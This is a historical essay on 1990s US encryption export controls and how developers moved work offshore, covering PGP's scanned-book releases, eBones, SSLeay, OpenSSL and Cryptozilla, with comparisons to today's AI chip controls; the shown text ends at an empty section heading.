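# Moving development offshore: encryption under US export controls, and AI today

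## What the encryption rules covered, and what they left free

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the 1990s the United States controlled exports of strong encryption much as it controlled exports of weapons. A company could sell it freely at home but needed a government licence to send it abroad. Some of the work then moved overseas. Volunteers in Norway rebuilt PGP, an American program for encrypting e-mail. Foreign programmers wrote the encryption components that American companies could not export with their products, and some American companies hired cryptographers abroad.

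These are cases of offshore relocation, which means doing work in another country because the rules at home forbid the work, or forbid selling or obtaining what it needs. The term excludes smuggling and foreign work that would have happened anyway. The issue has returned with artificial intelligence, as US export controls now cover advanced AI chips and Chinese laboratories have turned to data centres in South-East Asia for computing power.

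How easily work can move offshore depends on what has to cross the border and whose law applies to it afterward. For encryption, both depended on the detailed provisions of two sets of US regulations.

### Keys and key length

*Encryption and Globalization* (Swire and Ahmad, 2012) describes an encryption system as having three parts: a method for turning a readable message (plaintext) into an unreadable one (ciphertext), a method for turning it back, and a way to generate and distribute keys. Demand for such systems grew with the internet, because messages sent over it pass through machines whose owners are unknown to both the sender and the recipient.

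An eavesdropper who knows the method but lacks the key can try every possible key in turn. A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each added bit doubles the number of keys to try. The times below assume a machine that tests a billion keys a second, a rate chosen only for illustration.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | about 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
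| 56 bits | about 72 quadrillion | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²² years |

Lengthening a key from 40 bits to 56 multiplies the work of trying every key by 65,536, which an attacker can handle by buying more machines. Going from 56 bits to 128 multiplies it by about 4.7 × 10²¹, which is beyond any budget. Key length is a fair measure of strength only when there is no faster attack than trying every key. Key lengths for public-key systems such as RSA aren't comparable with these, because an attacker factors a large number instead of trying keys, so a 512-bit RSA key was weak by the standards of the late 1990s.

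### From the Munitions List to the Commerce Department

Until the end of 1996, most encryption fell under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's arms-export rules. Category XIII of the US Munitions List included cryptographic software that could keep information secret. Anything in that category was a "defense article", and its owner needed the State Department's approval to export it.

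Altman and McGlone, two export-control lawyers, described how this worked in *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls*, written as the rules changed in December 1996. The State Department relied almost entirely on the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and deciphers foreign communications, to decide which products needed a licence. "Export" had a wide meaning. It included carrying software out of the country on a floppy disk, re-exporting an American product from one foreign country to another, and telling a foreign national about controlled technology, even inside the United States.

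The exceptions depended on a product's function, whatever algorithm it used. The Commerce Department's milder rules covered cash machines, password protection, message authentication, data compression and pay television, although officials tended to ask questions if a product with a simple function had unusually strong encryption. The rules made no exception for software that anyone could already get abroad.

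On 30 December 1996 the Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) removed all but military encryption from the Munitions List. The department said the change did "not result in the decontrol of any of these items". Commercial encryption came under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the Commerce Department's rules for civilian goods with military uses, the same day. The Bureau of Export Administration (BXA), which later became the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), was in charge.

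The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) set stricter terms for encryption than the EAR set for other software. Exporters needed a licence for every destination except Canada. The EAR normally excludes published software, but it still covered published encryption software. It also normally excludes foreign products with a small share of American content, but the Bureau set that allowance at zero for encryption. Exporters could not argue that comparable products were already available abroad, because President Clinton had determined that exports might do harm even then.

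In practice, companies could export encryption with keys of up to 40 bits without much trouble. Under the 1996 rule, mass-market software using the RC2 or RC4 algorithm with a key of at most 40 bits, and an RSA key of at most 512 bits to exchange it, qualified for a review of seven working days. The applicant telephoned for a test message, encrypted it and sent in the result, so that officials could confirm that the product did what its maker claimed. Software that passed could be exported like any other retail program. Even 40-bit products therefore needed a government review, and Altman and McGlone list the belief that they were exempt from licensing among the common misconceptions of the time. Digital Data Security Limited, a New Zealand company that sold an encryption toolkit and had a long-running dispute with its own government over export permits, quotes an official letter that names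 the same combination, 40-bit RC4 and 512-bit RSA, as candidates for clearance without an evaluation.

Until the end of 1998, the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) let manufacturers export products with 56-bit keys, the length used by the US government's own Data Encryption Standard (DES), if they filed a plan to develop "key recovery" versions. These versions would let officials with legal authority read a user's messages without the user's knowledge. Manufacturers had to show progress every six months to keep the permission. Key-recovery products had no limit on key length. Everything else needed a case-by-case license until BXA's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) opened exports to private users in all destinations.

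### Four gaps

The first gap in the rules was for printed source code. In 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer in San Diego, asked the State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints working source code for several strong ciphers. The department answered that the book was free to leave the country. Karn then asked about a floppy disk holding the same code. As the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996) recounts, the department classed the disk as a defense article, and the Department of State (1995) upheld that ruling on appeal. According to a file index kept by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, the department reasoned that each listing on the disk was in its own file and had "the capability of being easily compiled into an executable subroutine".

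The difference between printed and electronic source code is real but small, since someone could type the printed code into a computer. BXA nonetheless wrote the distinction into the EAR in December 1996, in a note to section 734.3(b). A printed book of encryption source code was "not itself subject to the EAR", while the same code on a diskette or CD-ROM was. The agency said it was still considering whether to control printed code that a machine could scan, and reserved the right to do so. Volunteers abroad later scanned PGP from books.

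Under the rules, posting encryption code on a website, bulletin board or file server that foreigners could reach counted as an export, unless the person posting it took precautions. The server had to check that every requesting computer was in the United States and warn the recipient about the export rules, and the recipient had to acknowledge them.

Foreigners could write encryption abroad. Altman and McGlone call this the inherent limitation of the American approach, since export controls do not reach products developed overseas. But under section 734.4(h), American encryption code kept its American origin however much foreign code a programmer mixed with it, and anything later built on it abroad was also subject to the EAR. A foreign team that wanted to be clear of US law had to write its own code. It is hard to say whether section 734.4(h) covered a program that somebody abroad had typed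 in from a book, because the 1996 rule exempted printed code but had no provision for such a program.

Foreign developers also had to follow their own governments' export rules, so moving encryption work out of the United States helped only if the destination's rules were looser. By its own account, Digital Data Security Limited received a New Zealand permit in June 1996 that allowed only DES encryption and no source code, which made the export useless to the intended customer.

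The ITAR controls on encryption, and the EAR rule that replaced them, required licences for exports and re-exports but not for imports, so an American business could freely buy and install strong foreign encryption. Sending it abroad again required a licence, because any shipment out of the country counted as an export, wherever the product came from. An American vendor therefore could not import a foreign component, build it into its software and ship the result worldwide from California without a licence. Otherwise, the component had to reach foreign customers from a foreign source, and even then the controls could cover American software with a ready-made interface for it.

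The rules also left companies free to write, sell and run encryption of any strength inside the United States. That is why, as Altman and McGlone observe, export controls were the NSA's only effective means of limiting what people used overseas. Many vendors made two versions of a product, a strong one for the US market and a weak one for export. They already employed people who could build the strong version, but the law kept them from selling it to foreign customers.

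### The ban on technical assistance

Section 744.9 of the EAR, which BXA added in the same 1996 rule, limited Americans' use of all four gaps. US persons needed a licence to "provide technical assistance (including training) to foreign persons with the intent to aid" them in developing or manufacturing encryption products outside the United States that would have been controlled if they were American. Advice alone could break this rule, even if no product crossed a border. The idea was not new, because the ITAR had already controlled defense services as well as defense articles.

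US persons included citizens and permanent residents, wherever they were; organisations formed under US law, together with their foreign branches; and anyone physically in the United States. An American cryptographer who emigrated was therefore still a US person, while a Swedish cryptographer who had worked in Boston on a temporary visa stopped being one on leaving the country. The definition mentioned foreign branches but not subsidiaries incorporated under another country's law. On its wording, such a subsidiary was a foreign person, and its American parent needed a licence to help it develop strong encryption.

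This made each gap narrower than it looked. An American could publish a book of source code but could not coach foreign readers through turning it into a program. Foreigners could write their own encryption, but Americans could not work with them on it. A US company could buy a finished foreign component, but explaining to the supplier how to build it was risky. Engineers who had built a strong domestic version could not share what they knew with a team abroad.

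The ban did not apply to people who were already entitled to export the product in question to those they were helping. As written, this exception allowed help to Canadians, since exports to Canada needed no licence. Teaching or discussing cryptography, for example in a university course with foreign students, also did not by itself show the forbidden intent. This left much room to argue about when discussion became assistance.

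Section 744.9 lasted until October 2008, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Simplification* (2008) removed it. The agency had noticed that hardly anyone applied for a licence under the section; companies instead requested permission to give technical help in their applications to export encryption technology. The EAR's definition of technology already included instruction, training and consulting, so the agency relied on the technology control to cover such help. Section 744.9 had applied based on who was helping and why, but the technology control depends on whether the help draws on know-how that is of US origin or that the helper obtained in the United States. An American who had learned the subject entirely abroad would have fallen under Section 744.9 but might not fall under the technology control.

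### What can move

"Moving development offshore" can mean moving any of four things, and the legal position depends on which.

Code is the easiest part of development to move abroad. It usually crosses a border once, as a book, a disk or a download, and nobody can retrieve it afterward. Export law applies to that crossing. The AI counterpart of code is model weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

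Customs officers cannot inspect the knowledge people carry in their heads. The law can bind people by nationality or residence, as section 744.9 did, but that rule no longer applied once a foreigner went home with the knowledge.

Production means writing the software or training the model. The home country has little power to restrict production by foreigners working abroad with their own materials. It has more if they depend on something it controls, such as American code or chips.

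The last of the four is hosting, which means offering the finished product to users from a server. The server's owner can choose which country it is in. Putting American encryption code on a foreign server was itself an export, but the same was not true of Finnish code, as long as no American had helped write it.

Producing encryption software took a few skilled programmers and ordinary computers. Training a large AI model takes data, engineers, and thousands of specialised chips linked together in a data centre for weeks or months, with enough electricity and cooling to run them. Running the finished model takes far less. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can carry that in about 20 minutes, and a single server with a few high-end chips can hold it in memory.

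Hosting model weights for download takes only storage and bandwidth, much as hosting an encryption program did. Running a model as a public service also requires enough chips to serve everyone using it at once, for as long as the service lasts. The chips and the engineers can be in different countries. Remote access, the use of a data centre's computing power over a network, lets a laboratory train a model on machines that it has never owned and that never enter its country.

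## International releases of PGP

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) as free software in 1991. Copies soon spread abroad, and federal prosecutors spent three years investigating whether he had exported it illegally before dropping the case in January 1996. Simson Garfinkel, who wrote a book on PGP, complained in the Los Angeles Times article *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted* that the government had still not clearly ruled on whether putting software on the internet counted as exporting it.

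Ståle Schumacher, a Norwegian privacy activist, began issuing international releases of PGP in 1994, using American source code that somebody had exported without a licence. In 1997 he and other volunteers rebuilt the program from printed books instead, to avoid breaking US export law. The next year an American company used the same method to sell PGP in Europe and Asia.

### Versions 2.6.i to 2.6.3i

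Schumacher's versions differed from the American ones mainly because of patent law. PGP used RSA, which was patented in the United States and, by Schumacher's account, nowhere else. Version 2.3a, the free version in use worldwide in early 1994, probably infringed that patent when Americans ran it. In May 1994 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released a free version for the US market that used RSAREF, a set of routines from the company that held the patent, for its RSA calculations. MIT's releases also included a feature, which users called the "legal kludge", that made new keys and messages unreadable to version 2.3a to get Americans to upgrade.

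None of this helped users outside the United States, who had no patent to worry about. Programmers abroad began making their own variants, and soon there were ten versions of PGP instead of two, as Schumacher recalled in *Pretty Good Privacy version 2.6.3i* (1996), the notes for his third release. He made 2.6.i, and later 2.6.2i and 2.6.3i, to replace the variants with one program that had MIT's bug fixes but not its restrictions.

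Schumacher took out RSAREF and restored MPILIB, the arithmetic library Zimmermann had written for the original PGP. MPILIB did the same job but was slightly faster on most machines, and it could check signatures from very old versions of PGP, which RSAREF could not. He also let users switch off the legal kludge and fixed a bug that had limited keys to 2,047 bits instead of 2,048 on some computers. He marked off every change that American law did not allow, so that a user in the United States could compile the same source with one extra setting, link it to RSAREF and get a version that was legal there.

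The result was unofficial. Schumacher told users that it was "not approved by MIT or PRZ or NSA or the Pope or anyone else" (PRZ being Zimmermann). But he thought that people could legally use it almost anywhere except the United States, France, Iraq and a few other countries, and he answered three objections:

- **Illegal export.** Large parts of the code came from the United States, and taking them out had very likely broken the ITAR. He replied that the offence lay in the export and not in the use, and that he hadn't exported anything himself.
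- **The RSA patent.** It had no force outside the United States.
- **MIT's licence.** It forbade anyone to remove the legal kludge. Schumacher read that condition as applying only to versions with RSAREF in them.

His first answer is right for someone who only ran the program, but it doesn't address distribution. The ITAR also covered re-exports, and under the US government's interpretation, the University of Oslo re-exported the source whenever a German or Japanese user downloaded it from the university's server. The United States probably could not have enforced this against a Norwegian, and there is no sign that it tried.

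Programmers in the United States were easier to prosecute than those abroad. In the *Author's preface to the book* (1995), written in 1994 for a printed edition of PGP's source code, Zimmermann thanked Peter Gutmann, Branko Lankester and other programmers by name. He left out Hal Finney, who had also worked on version 2.0. According to a later footnote, this was because Finney lived in the United States, "within easy reach of US prosecutors".

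### From book to program

That printed edition, from MIT Press, was a first attempt to export PGP lawfully. Zimmermann noted in the preface that a reader could scan the book and turn it back into text with optical character recognition (OCR). He was also asking the State Department to rule that the book could be exported, as it had for *Applied Cryptography*.

In September 1995 Michael Hortmann, a mathematician at the University of Bremen, announced that his students had scanned the book of PGP source code. Its foreword warned that the book might not be exportable, but Hortmann (1995) remarked in *new source of PGP sourcecode* that international booksellers were shipping it anyway. He planned to keep the page images, the raw OCR output and the correction scripts to prove that his source code came from the book and not from an illegal download. He would publish nothing until he was sure that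 German law allowed it. Schumacher's 2.6.3i, released four months after the announcement, still descended from the smuggled electronic source.

Pretty Good Privacy, Inc., the company behind PGP 5.0, planned from the start for the program's source code to be scanned. Gene Hoffman, then its head of business development, worked out the idea with two lawyers, and the company printed the complete source in OCR-B, a typeface that machines read easily. It placed copies in bookshops around San Francisco Bay, hoping that a shop would post one abroad and reasoning that no prosecutor would charge a bookseller. That took too long. Hoffman says in *The History of Code is Free Speech* (2020) that he packed a FedEx box ready to ship and handed it to Lucky Green, a member of the cypherpunks, a loose group of pro-encryption activists. Green dropped it off at a FedEx office.

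Accounts from the time gave the company a much smaller part than Hoffman does. Schumacher wrote on his website that activists had bought the books and that Zimmermann and his company had "no part in this", according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* from the summer of 1997. An unnamed person at PGP told the journalist Declan McCullagh that the company had given out copies at a meeting on American soil and had no direct role in shipping them (*Crypto By the Book*, McCullagh 1998). Hoffman wrote his version 23 years later and gets at least one date wrong, placing the transfer of encryption from the State Department to Commerce after these events when it came before them. Still, he had no obvious reason in 2020 to exaggerate his own exposure. The difference matters mainly for the ban on technical assistance, since the rules allowed anyone to export the books. A company that arranges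 for foreigners to rebuild its software is closer to helping them than one that only publishes a book.

Each page carried checksums, short strings calculated from the text, for catching errors. After scanning, a volunteer's computer recalculated the checksums and compared them with the printed ones. A mismatch meant that the scan contained an error. In June 1997, Green appealed for proofreaders from outside the United States (*Re: New PGP signatures*, 1997). Each would receive 100 pages and would need a computer that could run the checking program, but no scanner.

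A proofreader using the name Antonomasia explained just after the work ended why the checking had been slow. OCR software is designed for ordinary language, so it turned "*bn" into "*ten" and "cfb" into "cib". It also misread some of the checksums, which made correct lines look wrong. Tabs and spaces were the worst nuisance, since a printed tab can be anywhere from zero to eight spaces wide. Programmers' comments, which have no effect on how the software runs, took up perhaps 30 per cent of the proofreading. Some of the paper went missing, and Antonomasia (1997), in *Text Formatting in Literary Works*, suspected that it had gone to a volunteer whom nobody could find later. The team had to repair the code from those pages without an original to compare it against.

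They finished in August at Hacking in Progress (HIP97), an open-air gathering in the Netherlands. Green brought a box of the remaining pages. For around two days, up to about 20 people, none of them American, worked in twos and threes across the campsite and brought completed files back to the cypherpunks' tent. They uploaded the source at about three in the morning, on what one participant remembered as a Sunday. It then went up on a website at the University of Oslo.

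That participant's account, Financial Cryptography's *Historical copy of PGP 5.0i for sale* (2008), also reproduces a description of the release that gives the usual figures of 12 books, over 6,000 pages, more than 70 people and over 1,000 hours. The Irish Times, drawing on Schumacher's page while the scanning was still under way, also reported 12 volumes and 6,000 pages. Antonomasia counted about 80 volunteers instead of 70. The numbers are consistent, since 6,000 pages in batches of 100 would occupy 60 proofreaders, and 1,000 hours works out at ten minutes a page. The only source for the hours is the project's own estimate.

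PGP 5.0 could get out of the United States without this effort. MIT's download page was meant to turn away foreign visitors, but a copy was on a Dutch server by the time The Irish Times ran its report. The volunteers spent their 1,000 hours producing a copy whose export was legal. This mattered to a company that wanted to sell the program, though private users had little reason to care.

Copyright still restricted the code after export law no longer did. *PGP International Freeware, Version 5.0 (Source Code Version)* (Pretty Good Privacy, Inc., 1997) allowed anyone outside the embargoed countries to pass on the scanned source, provided it was unmodified and free of charge. It prohibited commercial use. Distributing a modified or compiled version required the company's permission, which it would generally refuse. Programmers abroad could send the company their improvements if they declared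 that none of its staff had given them technical assistance.

### The Swiss version

Network Associates, a large American maker of security software, bought Pretty Good Privacy, Inc. in December 1997. On 19 March 1998 it announced that its Dutch subsidiary would sell a 128-bit version of PGP from cnlab, a small firm in Rapperswil, Switzerland. The subsidiary began shipping from Amsterdam the next day. It planned to sell the software in Britain, Germany, Australia, Japan and other countries that did not restrict imports of strong encryption.

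The company called the Swiss product "functionally equivalent" to PGP. According to a digest of a Financial Times report that Webb (1998) posted in *LYNX-DEV dodging the gun*, the company said it complied fully with US law because cnlab had worked outside the country, had received no technical assistance from the United States and had no American owners. Sun Microsystems, by contrast, owned 10 per cent of its Russian partner and was in trouble with the Commerce Department over a similar plan.

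How much cnlab actually developed is unclear. The Los Angeles Times' *Network Associates Crafts Overseas Deal to Sell Encryption* describes the product as one cnlab developed from source code that Network Associates had published. McCullagh's sources said the Swiss cryptographers had simply downloaded the scanned files from the international PGP site. Peter Watkins, the Network Associates manager in charge, told Tech Monitor that the company didn't know how cnlab had obtained the source. That answer suited the company because its legal position depended on having told cnlab nothing.

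Watkins's claim that no American company had tried this before was partly right. C2Net, a Californian firm, was already selling a web server with encryption it had developed overseas, but Network Associates was exporting an American program in printed form.

William Reinsch, the Commerce Department's under secretary for export administration, said he was disappointed and would look at the deal very closely. He told the Los Angeles Times that if Network Associates had provided nothing beyond published source code, it would not technically have broken the rules. But investigators could look for evidence of other help. They could also pursue cnlab if its product derived substantially from American technology, though Reinsch admitted that this would be hard to prove and that penalties against a foreign company were hard to enforce. Fines ran up to $50,000 per violation.

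Reinsch also had an argument that did not depend on secret help. He told the reporter Will Rodger that selling the program out of the Netherlands would be a re-export, and could be a crime if the product was at least 25 per cent American. That test was an odd one to apply, because the 1996 rule set the allowance for encryption at zero. A program compiled from PGP's own source would have failed either test. In Rodger's *PGP to be sold abroad* (1998), Cindy Cohn, the lawyer in a lawsuit against the encryption controls, argued that something that left the country as protected expression could not become an export item once it was abroad.

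### Was it legal?

Most of the people who called these releases legal had a stake in them. Schumacher told The Irish Times that everything about the scanning project was "perfectly legal". In its licence, Pretty Good Privacy, Inc. cited the exception for printed books, and Network Associates relied on the same exception in 1998. McCullagh quoted Ken Bass, a specialist in export law, as saying that the Swiss deal was legal. Zimmermann's 1995 preface lists Bass as a member of his defence team.

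The description of 5.0i in Financial Cryptography goes further than the others by calling it the first PGP that was "100% legal to use outside the USA", on the grounds that no source had left in electronic form. This contradicts Schumacher's own advice from 1996 that people abroad could legally use a smuggled PGP because only the export was a crime. It would be more exact to say that nobody broke US law in getting the 5.0i source to Norway.

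The legal support for that claim is good. The print exception covered the books. Despite the Bureau of Export Administration's reservation about scannable code, Reinsch still conceded in March 1998 that publication was not a violation. His concession is stronger evidence than the companies' assurances because he opposed the result. Hoffman adds that Commerce officials questioned the company's lawyer after the FedEx shipment and phoned two weeks later to say that selling a book was not illegal. If Hoffman remembers correctly, that call is the closest thing to an agency decision on PGP 5.0, but it was informal and dealt only with the book, not the program that volunteers made from it.

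No court seems to have ruled on either release. In August 1997, Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported*, a note in a computer-security newsletter, raised doubt about whether any judge had approved the route. *Junger v. Daley* was a related case, brought by a law professor who wanted to post encryption software on his website. Internet Library's summary of the case mentions the print exception, but the dispute was about the posting, so the court did not have to decide how the law treated printed code once a foreigner had scanned it.

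The cnlab version was harder to defend legally than the books. Because of section 734.4(h) of the EAR, Network Associates could not easily argue that a program compiled from PGP's source was no longer American. It could only argue, as Cohn did, that publication had permanently freed the code from export controls. In *Export Laws Challenged by Sale Of Encryption Software Abroad* (Markoff, 1998), Reinsch said that whether the product depended on an illegal export was "a question to be investigated". The department does not appear to have announced an answer. In December 1999 the government licensed Network Associates to ship full-strength PGP to most of the world (Weil, 1999, *U.S. allows PGP crypto exports*), so the company no longer needed a Swiss version.

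### Finished code, American design

The volunteers in Europe moved a finished program and tried hard not to change it. In a December message to a mailing list for the Debian operating system, Klecker (1997) described the source on the international site as almost exactly the same as MIT's, apart from RSAREF. Schumacher had done more programming on the 2.6 series, but mostly to correct and adapt what MIT had released.

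Zimmermann wrote in his preface that programmers all over the world had built on his first version of PGP, and that little of his own code was left apart from the arithmetic library, the one Schumacher restored. By 1997, though, a company in California decided what went into PGP. Under its licence, the company invited foreigners to send in improvements but did not allow them to publish their own. The archive in Oslo, which had mirrors in 18 other countries, later carried PGPi releases up to 6.0.2i, still numbered after the American originals. Anyone abroad who wanted to develop the program differently had to write a new one, as the German-led GnuPG project did.

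## Encryption modules built abroad for American software

The PGP volunteers took a complete program out of the United States, but other programmers found that they needed to move only the encryption work abroad. American projects removed the encryption from their software and published the rest, programmers abroad wrote the missing code from public specifications, and users outside the country combined the two.

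By June 1994, John Gilmore of Cygnus Support, a Californian company that maintained free software, was offering to organise such work. In *Kerberos-5 worldwide*, Gilmore (1994) proposed that Cygnus remove the encryption from Kerberos and get the export permissions, while collaborators abroad rewrote the missing parts "from scratch and publicly available materials", without looking at smuggled copies. American encryption code stayed under US control wherever it went, so borrowing even one routine could have brought the new version under that control too. Gilmore expected Americans to benefit as well, since they could import the foreign encryption code for their own version, though they could not export the combination.

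### Bones and eBones

Gilmore was thinking of Kerberos, a program that MIT developed in the 1980s to let users prove their identity over a network. A central server sends each user a message encrypted with a key derived from the user's password, and only someone who knows the password can decrypt it. Kerberos used DES, so MIT could not export it freely.

MIT's developers marked every call to the DES functions in Kerberos version 4 so that a compiler could skip it. A program called "piranha" then deleted the calls from the source code. Jaspan (1995) explains in *Kerberos Users' Frequently Asked Questions* that the result, called Bones, looked like Kerberos to other software but provided no security.

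In September 1990 Eric Young, a system programmer at Bond University in Australia, released eBones, which put the encryption back into Bones by adding his own DES routines and a patch that restored the calls to them. Oxbrow (1990), in *KB kerberos (export Bones.tar.Z)*, gives the compressed file sizes as 33 kilobytes for the DES routines, 16 for the patch and 666 for the complete package. By that rough measure, Young had to supply about 7 per cent of the program.

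Compatibility was harder because Young had no American copy to test against, and at first his DES routines did not match MIT's. He hoped to fix this with the help of Ultrix, a Digital Equipment Corporation operating system which included a compiled Kerberos. In another message that year, Young wrote that he could never call his libraries a replacement for MIT's until he had tried them with a working American version. Other programmers carried on the work after he left the university. By July 1995 Young believed that eBones worked fully with MIT's version 4, as he recalled in *NSA and the NCSA/Apache web servers* (Young, 1995).

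By then servers in at least six countries carried eBones. FreeBSD, a free operating system, had one copy of the code for Americans and another for everyone else. Murray (1995) said in *DES, eBones and crypt availble for non-US!* that the two differed only in comments and spacing. To keep them that way, programmers outside the United States had to match each American change with code that was legally available abroad.

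*Export request (CJR) filed for Kerberos Bones* (Gilmore, 1994) asked the State Department for a ruling on Bones, stressing that MIT had removed both the encryption routines and the calls to them. The State Department referred the request to the Commerce Department, which eventually confirmed that anyone could export Bones to any destination without paperwork. People had already been exporting it for years, and a reader of the Kerberos mailing list asked Gilmore why he had bothered. He replied that a mistake could mean ten years in prison. He thought the NSA gained from unclear rules because they discouraged cautious people from trying.

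### The control on hooks

MIT had removed the calls from Bones because the NSA read the ITAR as controlling software with "hooks", even if it contained no encryption. Programmers used "hook" to mean a place in a program where an encryption routine could be plugged in.

For Kerberos 5, this meant that leaving out the encryption code was not enough. MIT already kept that code in a separate file, and a user asked in 1994 why foreigners couldn't take the other file and write the encryption themselves. According to Mamros (1994), in *Internationalizing Kerberos V5*, exporting the other file was also illegal because it still contained calls to the encryption code. Someone would first have had to remove those calls, as MIT had done for Bones and as Gilmore had offered to do for version 5.

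In May 1995 the NSA applied the same reasoning to a web server written by the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois, telling NCSA that distributing it abroad was illegal. The server had hooks for Privacy Enhanced Mail, an encryption standard whose libraries users could obtain separately. The volunteers who developed Apache, a free server based on NCSA's code, then removed the hooks from their own program. They lived in several countries, including Australia, Britain and Poland, and felt unable to maintain two versions.

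Brian Behlendorf, one of Apache's founders, later described this in *Declaration of Brian Behlendorf*, for a lawsuit against the encryption controls. He said the government had asked the group to change its code or face criminal indictment. The project's own notice, *Why We Took PEM Out of Apache*, gives a milder account. It says that NCSA had advised the change without requiring it, that hardly anyone used the feature, and that the group did not want to become martyrs. The group also promised to link to any foreign site that published a patch to restore the code.

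Exporters could apply for a licence for hooks, and one contributor to a 1995 discussion of the Apache case had obtained one for a general-purpose hook together with an RSA encryption scheme. NSA officials told Rich Salz, a programmer at the Open Software Foundation, that they decided each case separately. Salz reported in *NSA, ITAR, NCSA and plug-in hooks* (1995) that code that handled blocks of data generically was acceptable, so a general-purpose hook had a better chance than one made for encryption. Many people preferred not to find out whether their hooks would be allowed. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, refused to publish a version of his encrypted file system with the encryption removed, because the company's lawyers believed that the hooks were controlled.

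### SSLeay, Apache-SSL and OpenSSL

Young's next project was a library for Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), Netscape's protocol for encrypting web traffic. His friend Tim Hudson suggested it in April 1995 because he wanted to use SSL in telnet, a program for logging in to remote computers. Young called the library SSLeay, adding his initials to the protocol's name.

Young already had the DES routines from eBones, and he could write several other parts from published documents. The rest was far more work than he had expected. He says in *SSLeay* (Young, 1995) that he knew nothing about public-key encryption or number theory when he started. He had to write a library for arithmetic on very large numbers to implement RSA. He also had to handle certificates, the signed files that a browser uses to identify the owner of a key. SSL itself was only a small part of the finished code.

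Young had a first version on a public server within about three months, although he worked on it mostly in his spare time. By August it could communicate with Netscape's browsers and servers if it had a certificate signed by Netscape. Young said he had written it entirely from publicly available material and that anyone could use it free of charge, even commercially. Hudson had already added it to several programs, including telnet and a web browser.

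RC4, the cipher that practically all web software used, was a trade secret of RSA Data Security until somebody posted it to an internet newsgroup in September 1994. Young wrote in 1996 that some people believed someone had broken a confidentiality agreement, while others thought someone had worked out the algorithm from a compiled program. He left the question open. Either way, a foreign-built module could depend on information that an American company had never agreed to publish.

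As with PGP, the RSA patent meant Americans had to use RSA's own routines for public-key operations. They could also leave out RC4 and IDEA, another cipher, when they built the library. Young suggested shipping a reduced version to the United States and letting users elsewhere replace it with a full one, since the application would work the same with either. He pointed out that people were proposing the reverse to get around US export rules.

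Ben Laurie, a British Apache developer, used SSLeay to build Apache-SSL. Since Apache no longer had hooks for encryption, he distributed changes to its source code that added the necessary calls, and he had to adapt them as Apache changed. Moving to version 1.0.1 was far more trouble than he expected.

In November 1995, Sameer Parekh's *SSL-encrypted apache web server available for beta-test* announced a server for US persons that combined Apache, SSLeay, Laurie's code and RSA's American library. His company, later called C2Net, went on to sell a secure server named Stronghold. Apache-SSL also had a free descendant, mod_ssl, which Ralf Engelschall created in April 1998, according to mod_ssl's *ssl overview*.

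Later that year, SSLeay's main authors, Young and Hudson, left to work for RSA's new Australian subsidiary. Other developers could continue the project because Hudson had written a licence that kept the published code free. Mark Cox and Engelschall, who both worked on Apache, discussed a successor in San Francisco in October 1998. In *Celebrating 20 years of OpenSSL* (Cox, 2018), Cox recalls that Engelschall started from two public versions of SSLeay and an unreleased one from C2Net. They first called the project OpenTLS, but changed it to OpenSSL because they thought users would recognise the name SSL more easily.

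The first release of OpenSSL appeared on 23 December 1998. Cox notes that four of the five founding team members were core Apache developers. US rules on technical assistance still kept Americans from working on it with foreigners. OpenSSL's source files still included Young's old instructions for fitting his DES library into Bones, in a note called *KERBEROS* (Young, 1995).

### Restoring encryption to Netscape

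Netscape sold its browser abroad with 40-bit encryption, while Americans could get a 128-bit version. An Australian programmer, Farrell McKay, wrote a utility called Fortify that upgraded the export browser to full strength. In *RSA Down Under* (McLellan, 1999), Vin McLellan, a consultant to RSA's parent company, attributes this to a weakness in the design of Netscape's encryption module. SSL's 40-bit mode ran RC4 with a 128-bit key and sent 88 of those bits unencrypted, so even the export browser had to contain a cipher capable of full strength. McKay could therefore unlock the module Netscape had already shipped instead of building a new one.

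Netscape published the source code of its browser, under the name Mozilla, on 31 March 1998, but had to leave out the encryption. A group of Australian programmers, including Young and Hudson, had already prepared to replace the missing code with SSLeay. As with eBones, they planned to distribute changes to the American source along with the module. They called their version Cryptozilla.

McLellan wrote in January 1999, nine months after the event, that the team had restored full-strength SSL overnight. He had a business connection with the company that had hired both men. Reports from the time do not show whether he was right. Tech Monitor announced the group's formation as Netscape released the code. In April the Linux news site LWN quoted the group as saying that its plans were "in a state of flux" and that it would begin with secure web connections. Cryptozilla was certainly available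 by 27 June, when John Young (1998), in *AU Cryptozilla Attack*, circulated an article about the Australian government's hostility to it.

The contemporary evidence therefore shows only that the work took less than three months. A first version that only secured web pages could plausibly have been written in one night, since SSLeay was three years old by then and already worked with Netscape's servers. A complete replacement for Netscape's encryption, which also protected e-mail, would have taken longer.

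The official project was much slower. The first Mozilla builds with encryption for Windows and Linux came out in March 2000, according to BetaNews' *Mozilla Crypto Released for Windows, Linux* (2000). By then the US government had relaxed its rules, and Netscape's owners had begun to publish the security code. The first partial release, in January 2000, omitted RSA's proprietary routines, according to Hecker's *Open Source Crypto and Mozilla* (2000).

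The Australians depended on a gap in their own country's law, which controlled exports of encryption on disks and other physical media but not over the internet. In June 1998 Robbie Costmeyer, the defence official in charge of strategic trade policy, suggested prosecuting Young and Hudson under the Weapons of Mass Destruction Act instead. According to McLellan, it soon became clear that Costmeyer did not speak for the government, and the communications minister described encryption as an opportunity for Australian companies.

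Programmers in New Zealand had less freedom. Digital Data Security Limited spent more than a year negotiating the sale of its encryption toolkit to a Californian company, partly because it could not tell the customer what the government would let it export. In June 1998 the government issued a permit that covered everything but required the software to be returned intact to the place it was exported from. In August it issued another permit, which allowed the export of full-strength encryption with source code.

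### Java and signed modules

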